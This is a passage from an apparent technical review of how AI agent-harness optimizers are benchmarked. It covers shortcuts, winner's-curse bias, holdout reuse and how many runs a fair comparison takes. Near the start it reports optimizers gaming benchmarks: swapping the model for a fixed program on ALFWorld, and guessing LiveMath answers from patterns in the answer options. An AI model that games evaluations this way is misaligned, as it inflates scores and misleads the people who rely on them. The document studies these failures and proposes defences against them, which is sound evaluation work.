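An optimizer can also raise its score by exploiting patterns in the benchmark, using only permitted feedback. The experiments by Tsui and colleagues contain two clear examples. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, nearly every unguided run replaced the language model with a fixed program that chose the actions. The average test score rose from 0.578 to 0.998, and the finished agents made almost no model calls. On LiveMath, most runs answered some multiple-choice questions using only patterns in the answer options, and the average score rose from 0.261 to 0.649.

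The ALFWorld program is the less serious case because it does complete the tasks, including games that the optimizer hadn't seen. A user who only needed those tasks done might prefer it to a slow and expensive model. Choosing an answer without doing the mathematics has no such use. In both cases, Tsui and colleagues say, the score rises without the agent becoming better in any general sense. Optimizers found these solutions about as often with $5 as with $25, so smaller budgets don't prevent them. A benchmark can rule out solutions like the ALFWorld program by requiring the agent to use its model, and can make the other kind harder by rewriting the answer options for the test.

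Held-out cases don't reveal such strategies, because these cases share the same regularities. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls these strategies benchmark-wide shortcuts. For example, in OfficeQA's documents, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit, such as millions of dollars, come directly before a table. A harness that always looks there for the unit will do well on new questions too, but may fail on documents with a different layout.

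They test for shortcuts by changing how the benchmark presents its tasks, while keeping the questions, answers and scoring the same. Write $R$ for the average score on the original benchmark and $R_b$ for the average score on the changed one. The part of the gain that disappears is

$$\Delta_b = \big[R(H) - R(H_0)\big] - \big[R_b(H) - R_b(H_0)\big]$$

The starting harness $H_0$ appears in both terms because the change could make the tasks harder for every agent. Comparing gains instead of scores removes that effect.

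Zhu and colleagues changed the formatting of the bug reports and the order of the fields in the tools' output on 21 held-out software tasks. HarnessEvolve, an existing optimization method, had gained 8.57 percentage points over the starting harness, but its gain fell to 3.81 points after the change. Their own method, CHASE, searches for such changes during optimization and penalizes harnesses that depend on the original format. Its gain fell from 11.43 to 10.48 points.

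The software result is suggestive but small. Assuming five rollouts per task, which is consistent with the reported percentages, HarnessEvolve's loss is five rollouts out of 105. A synthetic benchmark with known shortcuts provides stronger evidence. After Zhu and colleagues removed those shortcuts, CHASE's harness scored 38.3% and HarnessEvolve's scored 18.3%.

Ursekar and colleagues describe HarnessOpt-Bench as "hack-resistant, not hackproof" for much the same reason. They propose that future versions slightly vary the cases, the tools' behavior and the verifier from run to run, so that a strategy fitted to one fixed version no longer helps. The variations have to preserve the task's requirements, and deciding what those are takes judgment. A company whose documents always have the same layout would want its agent to exploit that layout, but a benchmark meant to measure general skill should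 change the layout to test how much of the gain remains.

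## Why do scores seen during the search overstate the result?

An optimizer usually submits the candidate with the best score. Every score is partly luck, and the top-scoring candidate has usually had more good luck than the others. The highest validation score is therefore too high on average, even if each score is right on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It inflates the scores in an optimizer's log, as well as published results when researchers choose a candidate and report its score on the same cases.

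### The best of eight equal candidates

Suppose an optimizer has 8 equally good candidates, each with a true success rate of 0.5, and runs each one once on 50 cases. If the errors are independent, each score has the standard error of about 0.07 calculated earlier. The highest of the 8 is expected to be 1.42 standard errors too high, so the best score averages about

$$0.5 + 1.42 \times 0.07 \approx 0.60$$

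The optimizer sees a candidate that solved 30 of 50 cases, but it would solve about 25 of 50 new ones. If the starting harness also has a true solve rate of 0.5, the run seems to have a lift of 0.10 when its real lift is zero.

Candidates usually do differ in quality. If their true scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's measured advantage over an average candidate has two parts:

$$m_k\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \text{SE}^2} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{m_k\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\text{SE}^2}}}_{\text{real advantage}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{m_k\,\text{SE}^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\text{SE}^2}}}_{\text{overstatement}}$$

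As before, $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. The real advantage is the quantity used earlier to compare two ways of spending 400 rollouts, and the overstatement can now be added to that comparison:

| Plan | $\sigma$ | Real advantage | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 candidates on 50 cases | 0.05 | 0.041 | 0.082 |
| 8 candidates on 50 cases | 0.15 | 0.193 | 0.043 |
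| 40 candidates on 10 cases | 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.326 |
| 40 candidates on 10 cases | 0.15 | 0.223 | 0.248 |

Testing many candidates with a few rollouts each can be a good way to find a strong one, but its score is a very poor estimate of how strong it is. When all candidates have had the same number of rollouts, the one with the highest score is still the best guess for the strongest.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive an equivalent formula for systems that keep a change whenever it scores better, and show that the bias grows when most changes are harmful. An edit that makes the agent worse by one standard error will still appear to help about 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured effect is too high by 1.5 standard errors on average.

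### Scoring every candidate on the same cases

The calculation above assumed independent errors, but optimizers often run their candidates on the same cases. The result of one rollout of candidate $k$ on case $x$ can be written as

$$r_{kx} = \mu_k + a_x + b_{kx} + \varepsilon_{kx}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the candidate's true score, $a_x$ is how easy the case is for every candidate, $b_{kx}$ is how well this candidate happens to suit this case, and $\varepsilon_{kx}$ is the luck of the rollout. An easy set of cases raises all the scores together, so it can't make one candidate stand out. It raises the starting harness's score as well and cancels out of the lift. For $k$ equally good candidates with $R$ rollouts on each of $n$ cases, the expected overstatement is therefore about

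$$m_k \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 / R}{n}}$$

Suppose every candidate solves half of the cases 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The true rate is still 0.5, but the overstatement for 8 candidates on 50 cases falls from 0.10 to 0.06. If each case always gave the same result for every candidate, there would be no overstatement.

Hu and Tang measured how much of the noise is shared between candidates in loops where a small language model rewrites its own instructions. Errors specific to one rewrite made up 44 to 60% of the noise variance in its measured gain. The rest was shared, because every rewrite was compared with the same current version. Sharing reduced the overstatement caused by picking the highest-scoring rewrite, but plenty of noise remained that could inflate its score.

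### Lucky rollouts and fit to particular cases

Rerunning the winner on the same cases corrects for lucky rollouts, because that luck doesn't carry over to new rollouts. It doesn't correct for $b_{kx}$, since a candidate that suits those particular cases will do well on them every time. Only testing on new cases can detect this fit, which may be accidental or may arise because the optimizer read the failures and wrote edits for them.

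In the following example, $\sigma_b^2 = 0.04$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 = 0.08$, again with 8 equally good candidates on 50 cases:

| Rollouts per case | Overstatement of the best score | Part due to fit, which rerunning can't remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Unlimited | 0.040 | 0.040 |

More rollouts reduce the total overstatement but increase the part due to fit, because when scores depend less on luck, the optimizer gets better at picking the candidate that suits these 50 cases.

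New cases are therefore a better use of rollouts than repeats, which make sense once a benchmark has run out of cases. Five rollouts on each of 50 cases leave an overstatement of 0.048, while one rollout on each of 250 cases leaves 0.031.

The optimizer also has to average the scores from repeated evaluations rather than keep the highest. On a measure that tracks the best score so far, such as Evo-Bench's AnytimeVal, an optimizer could do better on average just by evaluating the same harness repeatedly.

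### The drop from validation to test

Ursekar and colleagues had validation scores for 162 of the 180 main runs in HarnessOpt-Bench. In 115 of those 162 (71%), the submitted candidate's test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the search. The test cases may be harder than the validation cases, so Ursekar and colleagues conclude only that the best visible score is optimistic.

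This caution is justified because the 162 runs are not independent and share just four pairs of validation and test splits. If one task happened to get a harder test split, nearly all of its runs would show a drop for that reason alone. If the runs were independent, 115 drops would be far too many to be chance, since about half of the runs should show a drop with no bias and equally difficult splits. Scoring the starting harness several times on both splits would give a rough estimate of the difference in difficulty.

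The count also doesn't show how large the drops were. If an optimizer used its four validation passes on four equally good candidates, with true scores near the starting score and independent errors, the highest validation score would overstate the true score by an average of about 0.05 on OfficeQA and 0.07 on Terminal-Bench. Testing the candidates on the same cases would reduce both figures, but they aren't negligible next to the average lift of 0.10 on Terminal-Bench.

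Comparing lifts avoids part of the problem with unequal splits. *HarnessFlow* allows this for two of its six benchmarks, with scores in percent:

| Benchmark | Validation, start to final | Test, start to final | Validation lift | Test lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.60 to 79.20 | 67.10 to 75.40 | 11.60 | 8.30 |
| TAU2-bench | 59.35 to 81.30 | 63.98 to 81.83 | 21.95 | 17.85 |

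The lift shrank by 3 to 4 points on both benchmarks, but most of it remained. On TAU2-bench, the final test score was slightly higher than the validation score, so a count like the one in HarnessOpt-Bench would not have shown the shrinkage. With about 100 validation cases per benchmark, either difference could be due to chance.

A much larger drop occurred in one of VeRO's runs on MATH. The optimizer made sensible-looking changes to prompts and tools, and the validation score rose from 0.78 to 0.92. Ursekar and colleagues report that the test score showed no matching improvement and that the training score fell. The validation set had only 60 questions, so the rise amounts to about eight questions, while the test set had 486.

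The starting score may have inflated the lift as much as the final score did. The starting agent averaged 0.87 on the MATH test across VeRO's main experiment. If its true validation score was similar, the initial 0.78 was two standard errors too low and the final 0.92 about one too high. Because an error in either score can distort the lift, the starting harness should be measured as carefully as the winner. VeRO shows this run as one of a few selected examples, so it doesn't indicate how often such a drop happens.

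Small subsets can mislead an optimizer in the same way. In VeRO's study of terminal tasks, one optimizer saw its agent solve 9 of 20 tasks (45%), which suggested an improvement. On all 89 tasks, the final agent did no better than the original.

### Reporting on the cases used for selection

VeRO has no separate test split for GAIA, so the scores that Ursekar and colleagues report on its 87 validation questions may include some selection bias. If an optimizer had four candidates, each with a true score of 0.15 and independent errors, the best would appear to score about 0.19. Averaging over three runs wouldn't remove this bias, because it raises the score in every run.

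The best setup's gain of 0.19 is too large for selection to explain. Several weaker setups gained only 0.04 to 0.07, and selection could account for a good part of that. In the separate budget experiment, the chosen version was evaluated again before its score was reported. This removes the effect of lucky rollouts on the score, but not the effect of any overfitting to the 87 questions.

*Object-Oriented Harness* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) points out that Meta-Harness has the same weakness in its TerminalBench-2 experiment, which also used its search tasks for the final evaluation. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* instead evolves harnesses on one set of tasks and tests them on another.

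### Using the same holdout repeatedly

An optimizer writes each new candidate after seeing how the earlier ones scored, which the discussion so far has ignored. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* why this makes the problem harder. An analyst who fixes a list of hypotheses in advance can easily correct for testing all of them on the same data. But if each result influences the next hypothesis, information about the holdout (the cases set aside for checking results) leaks into the hypotheses, and the usual correction no longer works.

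One of their arguments bounds the chance of a misleading score by counting bits. If $k$ bits are enough to describe all the answers so far, there are at most $2^k$ possible sets of answers, and each leads to one next hypothesis. If each of these hypotheses on its own has a misleading score with probability at most $\beta$, the chosen one has a misleading score with probability at most $2^k \beta$.

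This is a reason to show the optimizer only average scores. An average over 98 pass-or-fail cases has 99 possible values, or about 6.6 bits, whereas the individual results take 98 bits. After three averages, there are up to $99^3$, or about 970,000, possible versions of the fourth candidate. Combining this count with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives 95% confidence that the fourth score is at most 0.29 too high. After three full sets of individual results, the same calculation gives no useful limit.

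Even a bound of 0.29 is too loose to be useful in practice. The real overstatement is probably much smaller, because the bound has to hold even for an optimizer that exploits every bit in the worst possible way.

Dwork and colleagues also propose Thresholdout, an algorithm that reveals less. It compares a result on the training data with the corresponding result on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree; otherwise, the analyst gets a deliberately noisy answer. The holdout can then support a number of queries exponential in its size, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits is at most quadratic in that size.

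*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit repeatedly and adjust their entries to the leaderboard. Its algorithm shows a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, so contestants can't use small random improvements to guide their next entries. In harness optimization, this would also hide small real improvements, and with 36 or 98 validation cases the margin would have to be large.

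Hu and Tang measured how the bias accumulates when a loop repeatedly revises an instruction. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in that set, the final score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points above. The experiments mostly used small models and started from one-sentence instructions, so gaps of this size may not carry over to coding agents that edit whole programs. However, gains from two established prompt optimizers were also overstated with 16 validation questions, by up to 26 points for GEPA and up to 7 for MIPROv2.

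A candidate that wins by luck may also hold back the rest of the search, because later candidates have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with lock-in, but they didn't isolate its effect. Drawing new selection questions in every round didn't improve the final gain, although they tried this in only one setting with three runs.

### Which remedies help

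The winner's curse remains even when the optimizer sees only average validation scores, because it still picks the highest average. All 115 drops in HarnessOpt-Bench happened with this kind of feedback.

Scoring each candidate several times reduces the effect of lucky rollouts. *HarnessFlow* runs every candidate five times on each validation case, and Ursekar and colleagues recommend evaluating each version several times in future work. For 15 candidates and 100 cases, five repeats mean 7,500 rollouts instead of 1,500. Scoring every candidate once, then rerunning only the two or three best and choosing between them on the new scores alone, would take fewer rollouts. HarnessFlow also lets the optimizer read records of the individual validation tasks, so some of the shrinkage in its lifts could come from edits that fit those tasks.

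An optimizer can also correct for noise by pulling each score toward the average, more strongly when the score rests on fewer cases. The fraction of a candidate's measured advantage over the average to keep is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \text{SE}^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores and SE is the standard error of the measured score. If the average candidate scores 0.50 and $\sigma$ is 0.10, a score of 0.70 on 10 cases shrinks to about 0.56, while 0.65 on 100 cases shrinks to 0.62, so the second candidate is the better choice. Hu and Tang tested this kind of correction on their own data. With 16 questions, it brought the winners' average measured advantage within 0.6 points of the held-out value, compared with 5.0 points before, although the estimate from any single run was imprecise.

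Stricter rules for accepting a change have been less successful. Hu and Tang tried several, including one that chose a candidate on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. None beat keeping the candidate with the best score over a whole run. A strict rule rejects useful edits as well as some harmful ones.

The best remedy for an overstated score is a single evaluation on new cases after the choice is final. HarnessOpt-Bench does this, scoring the submitted candidate three times on each test case. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and current instructions on just 64 unused questions removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Testing on new cases also doesn't improve a poor choice.

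The test split must not be used for any choice, including choices by the researchers. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the effect of breaking this rule in AutoML, software that automatically tries many machine-learning models. Choosing models on the test data instead of the validation data raised the reported accuracy by 0.27 percentage points at the largest budget, and the bias grew with the number of models tried. The 0.27-point increase was about a fifth of the theoretical upper bound, partly because the two figures measure slightly different things. The bound implies that the noise in each score was below one point. Agent benchmarks have several points of noise, so the same practice would probably bias their scores more.

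A benchmark can enforce one test per run, but it can't easily stop a developer from running an optimizer twenty times and publishing the best test score. Competitions have a similar problem with contestants who open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Few agent benchmarks could supply that many cases. It would be more practical to require developers to register their runs in advance and report all of them, and to replace the test cases from time to time.

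## How many runs does it take to tell two optimizers apart?

Scoring a submitted candidate on unused cases gives a fair estimate of how good that candidate is, but not of how good the same optimizer's next candidate would be. Lu and colleagues ran Kimi K2.5 three times on the mathematics domain of the Meta-Agent Challenge, with the same instructions and time limit, and the agents it built scored 0.317, 0.700 and 0.033. Someone who saw only the second run would have placed Kimi K2.5 close to Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 0.744, while someone who saw only the third would have concluded that it couldn't do the task.

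### Where the variation comes from

Two equally good optimizers can score differently by chance for three reasons. An optimizer takes a different path in each run because its model's output is partly random. The target agent's rollouts also vary, so the same candidate gets a slightly different score each time it is tested. And the test cases are a sample, which may happen to suit one optimizer's agents better.

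Suppose that each optimizer completes $R$ runs, and that each submitted candidate gets $K$ rollouts on each of the same $n$ test cases. If the two optimizers are equally variable, the variance of the measured gap between their average scores is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{2}{R}\left(\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{roll}}^2}{nK}\right) + \frac{\sigma_{\text{case}}^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the run-to-run standard deviation of the submitted candidate's true score on these cases. $\sigma_{\text{roll}}^2$ is the average variance of a single rollout's score on a given case. $\sigma_{\text{case}}$ measures how much the score gap between the two optimizers' typical agents varies from case to case. Case difficulty cancels out because both optimizers face the same cases.

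The number of rollouts $K$ affects only one of the three terms. Rescoring a candidate shows more precisely how good that candidate is, but it can't show whether the optimizer was lucky to find it. The following example uses $\sigma_{\text{run}} = 0.08$ and $\sigma_{\text{roll}}^2 = 0.08$, which are realistic values, and $\sigma_{\text{case}} = 0.20$, which is a guess:

| Plan | Standard error of the gap |
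|---|---|
| 3 runs each, 66 cases, 3 rollouts per case | 0.072 |
| Ten times the rollouts per case | 0.070 |
| Ten times the cases | 0.066 |
| Ten times the runs | 0.033 |

Even with unlimited runs, a standard error of 0.025 would remain, because all the runs use the same 66 cases. This remaining error applies only when comparing the optimizers on cases of this kind in general, not just on these 66.

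### How large each part is

Ursekar and colleagues report enough detail about HarnessOpt-Bench to estimate two of the three parts. They give the standard error across three runs for each pairing of model and coding harness. They also scored the starting harnesses and five off-the-shelf agents in three separate rounds, which shows how much an unchanged agent's score varies. The table converts both into test score points.

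| Task | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error after scoring one agent three times | Share of the variance between runs that comes from rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 0.082 | 0.019 | 5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.067 | 0.021 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.044 | 0.022 | 25% |
| GAIA | 0.081 | 0.020 | 6% |

(The OfficeQA figure leaves out one off-the-shelf agent whose rounds differed far more than independent rollouts could explain. A service may have failed during one of them.)

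Most of the variation between runs comes from real differences between the candidates that the same optimizer submits. On OfficeQA, perfect scoring would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.082 to 0.080.

VeRO's comparison of instructions shows the same thing with a much larger test. Ursekar and colleagues scored the simple GAIA agent on the 890 questions of FACTS, so sampling error in a single score is at most about 1.7 percentage points. The four runs with the longer Cookbook+Reasoning instructions scored 62.4, 54.8, 49.3 and 65.2, and the four with the Minimal instructions scored 48.8, 54.8, 60.6 and 50.8. The Cookbook+Reasoning runs average 4.2 points higher, but if one run were picked at random from each set, the Minimal run would score higher a quarter of the time. Reliably detecting a true gap of that size would take about 36 runs with each set of instructions, and more questions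 would hardly reduce that number.

Rollout noise matters more in a comparison between two fixed agents. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes research in which ten reruns of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified gave scores 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. The HarnessOpt-Bench estimate of rollout variance, 0.08, would predict a spread of around 4 points on about 500 tasks, so it seems to be about right for other agents too.

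A benchmark with a fixed budget has to divide it between new runs and repeated scoring. The best number of scoring passes per candidate is roughly

$$K^* \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of one search}}{\text{cost of one scoring pass}} \times \frac{\text{rollout variance of one pass}}{\text{true variance between runs}}}$$

On both OfficeQA and Terminal-Bench, a search can use about six times as many rollouts as one pass over the test cases. With the variances above, $K^*$ is about 1 on OfficeQA and between 2 and 3 on Terminal-Bench, which has fewer test cases. HarnessOpt-Bench uses 3 passes everywhere. That is reasonable, especially since this calculation ignores the cost of the optimizer's own model, which makes new runs more expensive, but going from 3 passes to 10 would be a waste.

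### A power calculation

Suppose a benchmark designer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\delta$ between two optimizers, using the usual 5% significance level. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the final score between runs, each optimizer needs about

$$R \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. For $\sigma = 0.10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 63 runs each.

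A standard deviation of 0.10 is realistic. In HarnessOpt-Bench, the standard deviation of normalized gain between runs is about 0.06 on Terminal-Bench, 0.08 on GAIA, 0.12 on OfficeQA and 0.13 on BrowseComp-Plus, and pooling the four gives 0.10. The table shows how the number of runs needed changes with the standard deviation and the gap between the two optimizers.

| True gap | Runs each if $\sigma = 0.06$ | Runs each if $\sigma = 0.10$ | Runs each if $\sigma = 0.13$ |
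|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23 | 63 | 107 |
| 0.10 | 6 | 16 | 27 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The smallest numbers are too low because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known. A t-test, which estimates $\sigma$ from the same runs, needs 6 runs per optimizer instead of 4 to detect a gap of 0.20 when $\sigma$ is 0.10. With three runs per optimizer and the same $\sigma$, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is at least about 0.31.

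Small experiments also get the order wrong fairly often. If the true gap is 0.05 and $\sigma$ is 0.10, the worse optimizer has the higher average 36% of the time with one run each and 27% of the time with three.

Few groups could afford 63 runs per optimizer. Each pass over the terminal tasks cost \$180 in VeRO, so a run with two passes for the search and one for the final score would cost about \$540. Comparing two optimizers on one task would take 126 such runs, for a total of about \$68,000. Benchmarks mostly have to settle for detecting large gaps or combine evidence from several tasks.

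### Testing one result case by case

Testing whether a single submitted candidate really beats the starting harness is simpler. Both agents face the same cases, so their results can be paired by case, which makes the comparison more precise.

In VeRO's most successful Terminal-Bench run, which raised the number of passed tasks from 27 to 33 out of 89, 12 tasks changed from fail to pass and 6 from pass to fail. The other 71 tasks had the same result both times, so they don't favor either agent. If the edits had made no difference, each of the 18 changed tasks would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would have had probability

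$$p = 2 \sum_{k=12}^{18} \binom{18}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{18} \approx 0.24$$

This is the exact McNemar test. A p-value of 0.24 means that chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in four. With 18 changed tasks, the split would have to be at least 14 to 4 to reach the 5% level. The other two runs in the study give even weaker evidence of a difference. One gained 10 tasks and lost 7 ($p \approx 0.63$), and the other gained 6 and lost 6.

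Pairing the two agents' results on the same 89 tasks gives a standard error of 0.047 for the difference in pass rates. With separate sets of 89 tasks, it would be about 0.071. When each agent has several rollouts per task, the standard error is the standard deviation of the per-task differences in average score, divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tasks.

Three tasks that the original agent had passed failed in all three runs. Ursekar and colleagues infer that these tasks are especially fragile, which may be true, but all three runs share a single baseline rollout on each task, and some of the baseline passes were probably lucky. If the original agent solves a task 30% of the time and happened to solve it in the baseline, it would fail all of the next three attempts 34% of the time, even without any edits. A few more rollouts of the starting harness would have shown whether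 the baseline passes were lucky.

The test also compares two harnesses and doesn't measure how reliable the optimizer is. Even a $p$ of 0.001 would show only that this run found an improvement. A claim about the optimizer requires more optimization runs.

### The HarnessOpt-Bench ranking

HarnessOpt-Bench has the most thorough published comparison of optimizers. Its main experiment, the core grid, has 180 runs, three for each combination of model, coding harness and task. Ursekar and colleagues leave the native harnesses out of the ranking. They rank the five models separately on each of the eight combinations of task and shared harness, then average the ranks. The average gains below are calculated from their results.

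| Model | Average rank | Average normalized gain |
|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-5 | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| kimi-k3 | 2.75 | 0.33 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 3.12 | 0.29 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 3.12 | 0.29 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 4.88 | 0.18 |

To decide which differences are real, they resample the three runs for each combination of model, harness and task, drawing three with replacement, so a run can appear more than once or not at all. They then recompute all the ranks and repeat the procedure 50,000 times. They count two models as separated if the middle 95% of the resampled differences in rank excludes zero.

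Seven of the ten pairs pass this test. Claude-opus-5 ranks above every other model and gpt-5.6-terra ranks below every other model, but the test does not separate the three in the middle.

Three runs per combination are too few to tell the models apart on a single task. But the ranking uses 24 runs per model. With a standard deviation of 0.10, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.08 in average gain. Claude-opus-5 leads the next model by 0.12, and gpt-5.6-terra trails by 0.11. The middle three are within 0.04 of one another, too close for 24 runs to separate reliably.

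If the true gap between kimi-k3 and gpt-5.6-sol is about as large as it appears, telling them apart would take around 14 runs per combination instead of 3. Telling claude-sonnet-5 from gpt-5.6-sol would take thousands, and the difference would be too small to matter. A sensible design would start every model with a few runs and add more only for close pairs that matter. The final analysis would have to correct for the repeated checks, because someone who keeps adding runs until a gap appears significant will eventually find one by luck.

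### What resampling three runs can support

Three runs give little information about how much an optimizer's results vary, and resampling can't add any. For a single combination, there are 27 equally likely ways to draw three runs in order. One picks the lowest run three times, and another picks the highest three times. Each has a 3.7% chance, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval for the average extends from the lowest run to the highest. All three runs fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so this "95%" interval contains the median only 75% of the time.

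Pooling eight combinations per model mostly removes this problem. A smaller problem is that resampling three runs understates the variance of their average by a third. If the ranking used average gains, an interval labeled 95% would contain the true difference about 89% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply exactly to ranks, but their intervals are probably somewhat too narrow as well.

The seven separations would probably survive a correction for testing ten pairs. If all five models were equally good, we would expect about one false separation rather than seven. Every separated pair also differs by at least 1.6 places in average rank, while no unseparated pair differs by more than 0.4, so no pair is near the borderline in rank.

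The choice of tasks is a larger limitation. Resampling keeps the four tasks and their test cases fixed, so it estimates whether the ranking would hold if someone repeated the experiment on those tasks, not whether it would hold on others. Claude-opus-5 had the highest average gain on all four tasks, but if two models were equally good, one would still beat the other on all four one time in eight. Counting wins alone, a benchmark needs at least six tasks before winning all of them is significant at the 5% level.

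Using two coding harnesses helps check whether the order of the models depends on the starting harness, but it doesn't double the number of tasks, because results on the same task tend to resemble each other. Kimi-k3 had a higher average gain than claude-sonnet-5 on all four tasks in mini-swe-agent, but claude-sonnet-5 ranked higher on average in opencode. More runs in one harness might eventually separate these two models, but the result might still not hold in the other.

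The ranking is best read as three groups, with one model ahead, three in the middle and one behind. In an earlier version of the study, with 111 scored runs, Ursekar and colleagues found that optimizers differed more by model than by coding harness, which is compatible with this grouping. As of early December 2026, no HarnessOpt-Bench results for newer models appear to have been published, so the groups describe the frontier models of mid-2026.

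### Successive releases

Large differences are easier to detect, and models released months apart tend to differ more than rivals released together. Ursekar and colleagues therefore compared successive releases to check whether HarnessOpt-Bench can detect progress. They tested five Claude Opus releases, versions 4.5 through 5, and five GPT releases, versions 5.1 through 5.6, all released between November 2025 and July 2026. They ran each release three times in each of three settings: OfficeQA in the family's native coding harness, GAIA in the native harness, and GAIA in opencode. This took 72 runs beyond the core grid.

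In all six series, the newest release gained more than the oldest by a margin that passed a resampling test. The rank correlation between release order and average gain ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. With five releases, a correlation of at least 0.90 means at most one neighboring pair is out of order, which would happen only 4% of the time if the order were random. The six series aren't independent, because each family's releases appear in three of them. But even if each family counted only once, the probability of getting two such results by chance would be about one in 600.

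This is good evidence that newer models are better optimizers in these settings, though it is weaker evidence about any single step. At least three of the four steps in each series were increases, but with three runs per release, a small increase or decrease could be luck. The series also can't show what improved, because newer models write better code and may work for longer, and HarnessOpt-Bench sets no limit on the optimizer's own tokens.

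### How other benchmarks repeat their runs

| Experiment | Runs per condition | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| HarnessOpt-Bench | 3 | Mean and standard error |
| VeRO, main experiment | 3 | Mean and best run |
| VeRO, comparison of instructions | 4 | Every run |
| VeRO on Terminal-Bench | 1 | The single result |
| AGL-SKILL | Up to 3 | Mean |
| Meta-Agent Challenge | 3 | Every run, mean and standard deviation |
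| Evo-Bench | 1 | The single result |

In VeRO's main experiment, Ursekar and colleagues did not score candidates repeatedly. They write that three runs capture the randomness of the optimizer but not that of the evaluation. The spread between their runs, however, includes both, because each run's score depends on its own rollouts. Separating the two would require repeated scores, but optimizers can be compared without separating them. More runs would help VeRO more than the repeated scoring they recommend.

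Reporting the best of three runs is less helpful because it favors erratic optimizers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, VeRO's orchestrator setup reached 0.72 on the customer-service task, the highest score of any setup, and Ursekar and colleagues point out that it beat the larger Claude Opus 4.5. But Sonnet's three runs averaged 0.51, so the other two must have averaged about 0.40, hardly above the starting score of 0.38. Opus averaged 0.55, with a best run of 0.57. A user who could run the optimizer only once would probably prefer Opus.

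Huang and colleagues ran every Evo-Bench experiment once. The top two optimizers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 46.3 and 45.8. Rollout noise alone would give the difference between two such scores a standard error of roughly 2 points, so their order is very weak evidence of which optimizer is better. The scores for general tasks are coarser still because they cover only 64 cases, so the gap between 59.4 and 56.3 is a difference of two cases.

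Variation between runs comes on top of that, and one run isn't enough to measure it. If it were 4.4 points, as on Terminal-Bench, the least variable task in HarnessOpt-Bench, the best and worst of nine equally good optimizers would typically score about 13 points apart. The gap between the best and worst of the nine in Evo-Bench is 10.4 points. Evo-Bench has a larger and more varied test set, so its runs may well be more consistent, but much of its leaderboard's order could still be luck. The finding that optimizers improve the harness is much safer, because all nine gained at least 6.2 points.

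Huang and colleagues came close to replicating their Evo-Bench experiment when they repeated it with two other target models, using GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max as optimizers. GLM-5.2 finished ahead with all three target models, by 1.3, 2.0 and 5.7 points. If the two optimizers were equally good, one of them would still win all three comparisons one time in four, so this is mild support for GLM-5.2. A designer limited to a few runs could spread them over different settings in this way, which also tests whether the result depends on one setting.

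In the AGL-SKILL experiments, Codex and GitHub Copilot both ran gpt-5.6-sol, so any gap between their scores comes from the coding harness or from chance. Tsui and colleagues report that the gap stayed within the spread of repeated runs on every benchmark, and they attribute most of the other differences between conditions to the same variation. Changes in the averages are often hard to explain otherwise. For example, when Claude Code had instructions to work in two phases, its average on the household tasks in ALFWorld fell from 0.861 to 0.652 and then rose to 0.998 as the budget increased from \$5 to \$10 to \$25.

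But a gap within the noise can still be real. On LiveMath, Codex led Copilot at all three budgets without guidance, by 0.10, 0.09 and 0.04. Across all 11 combinations of guidance and budget, its average lead was 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.025. These results are compatible with both no difference and a lead of nearly 0.10. Showing that two optimizers are practically equal requires a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude every gap that matters, which takes at least as many runs as detecting such a gap.

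### When some runs fail completely

The formulas above work best when runs vary smoothly around an average, which they often don't in the Meta-Agent Challenge. Lu and colleagues found a standard deviation above 0.1 across the three runs in a third of their combinations of model and domain. For repeated runs of the human-built agents, which don't change between runs, the standard deviation never exceeded 0.053. The high variance therefore comes mostly from differences in what the optimizers built rather than from the benchmark's scoring.

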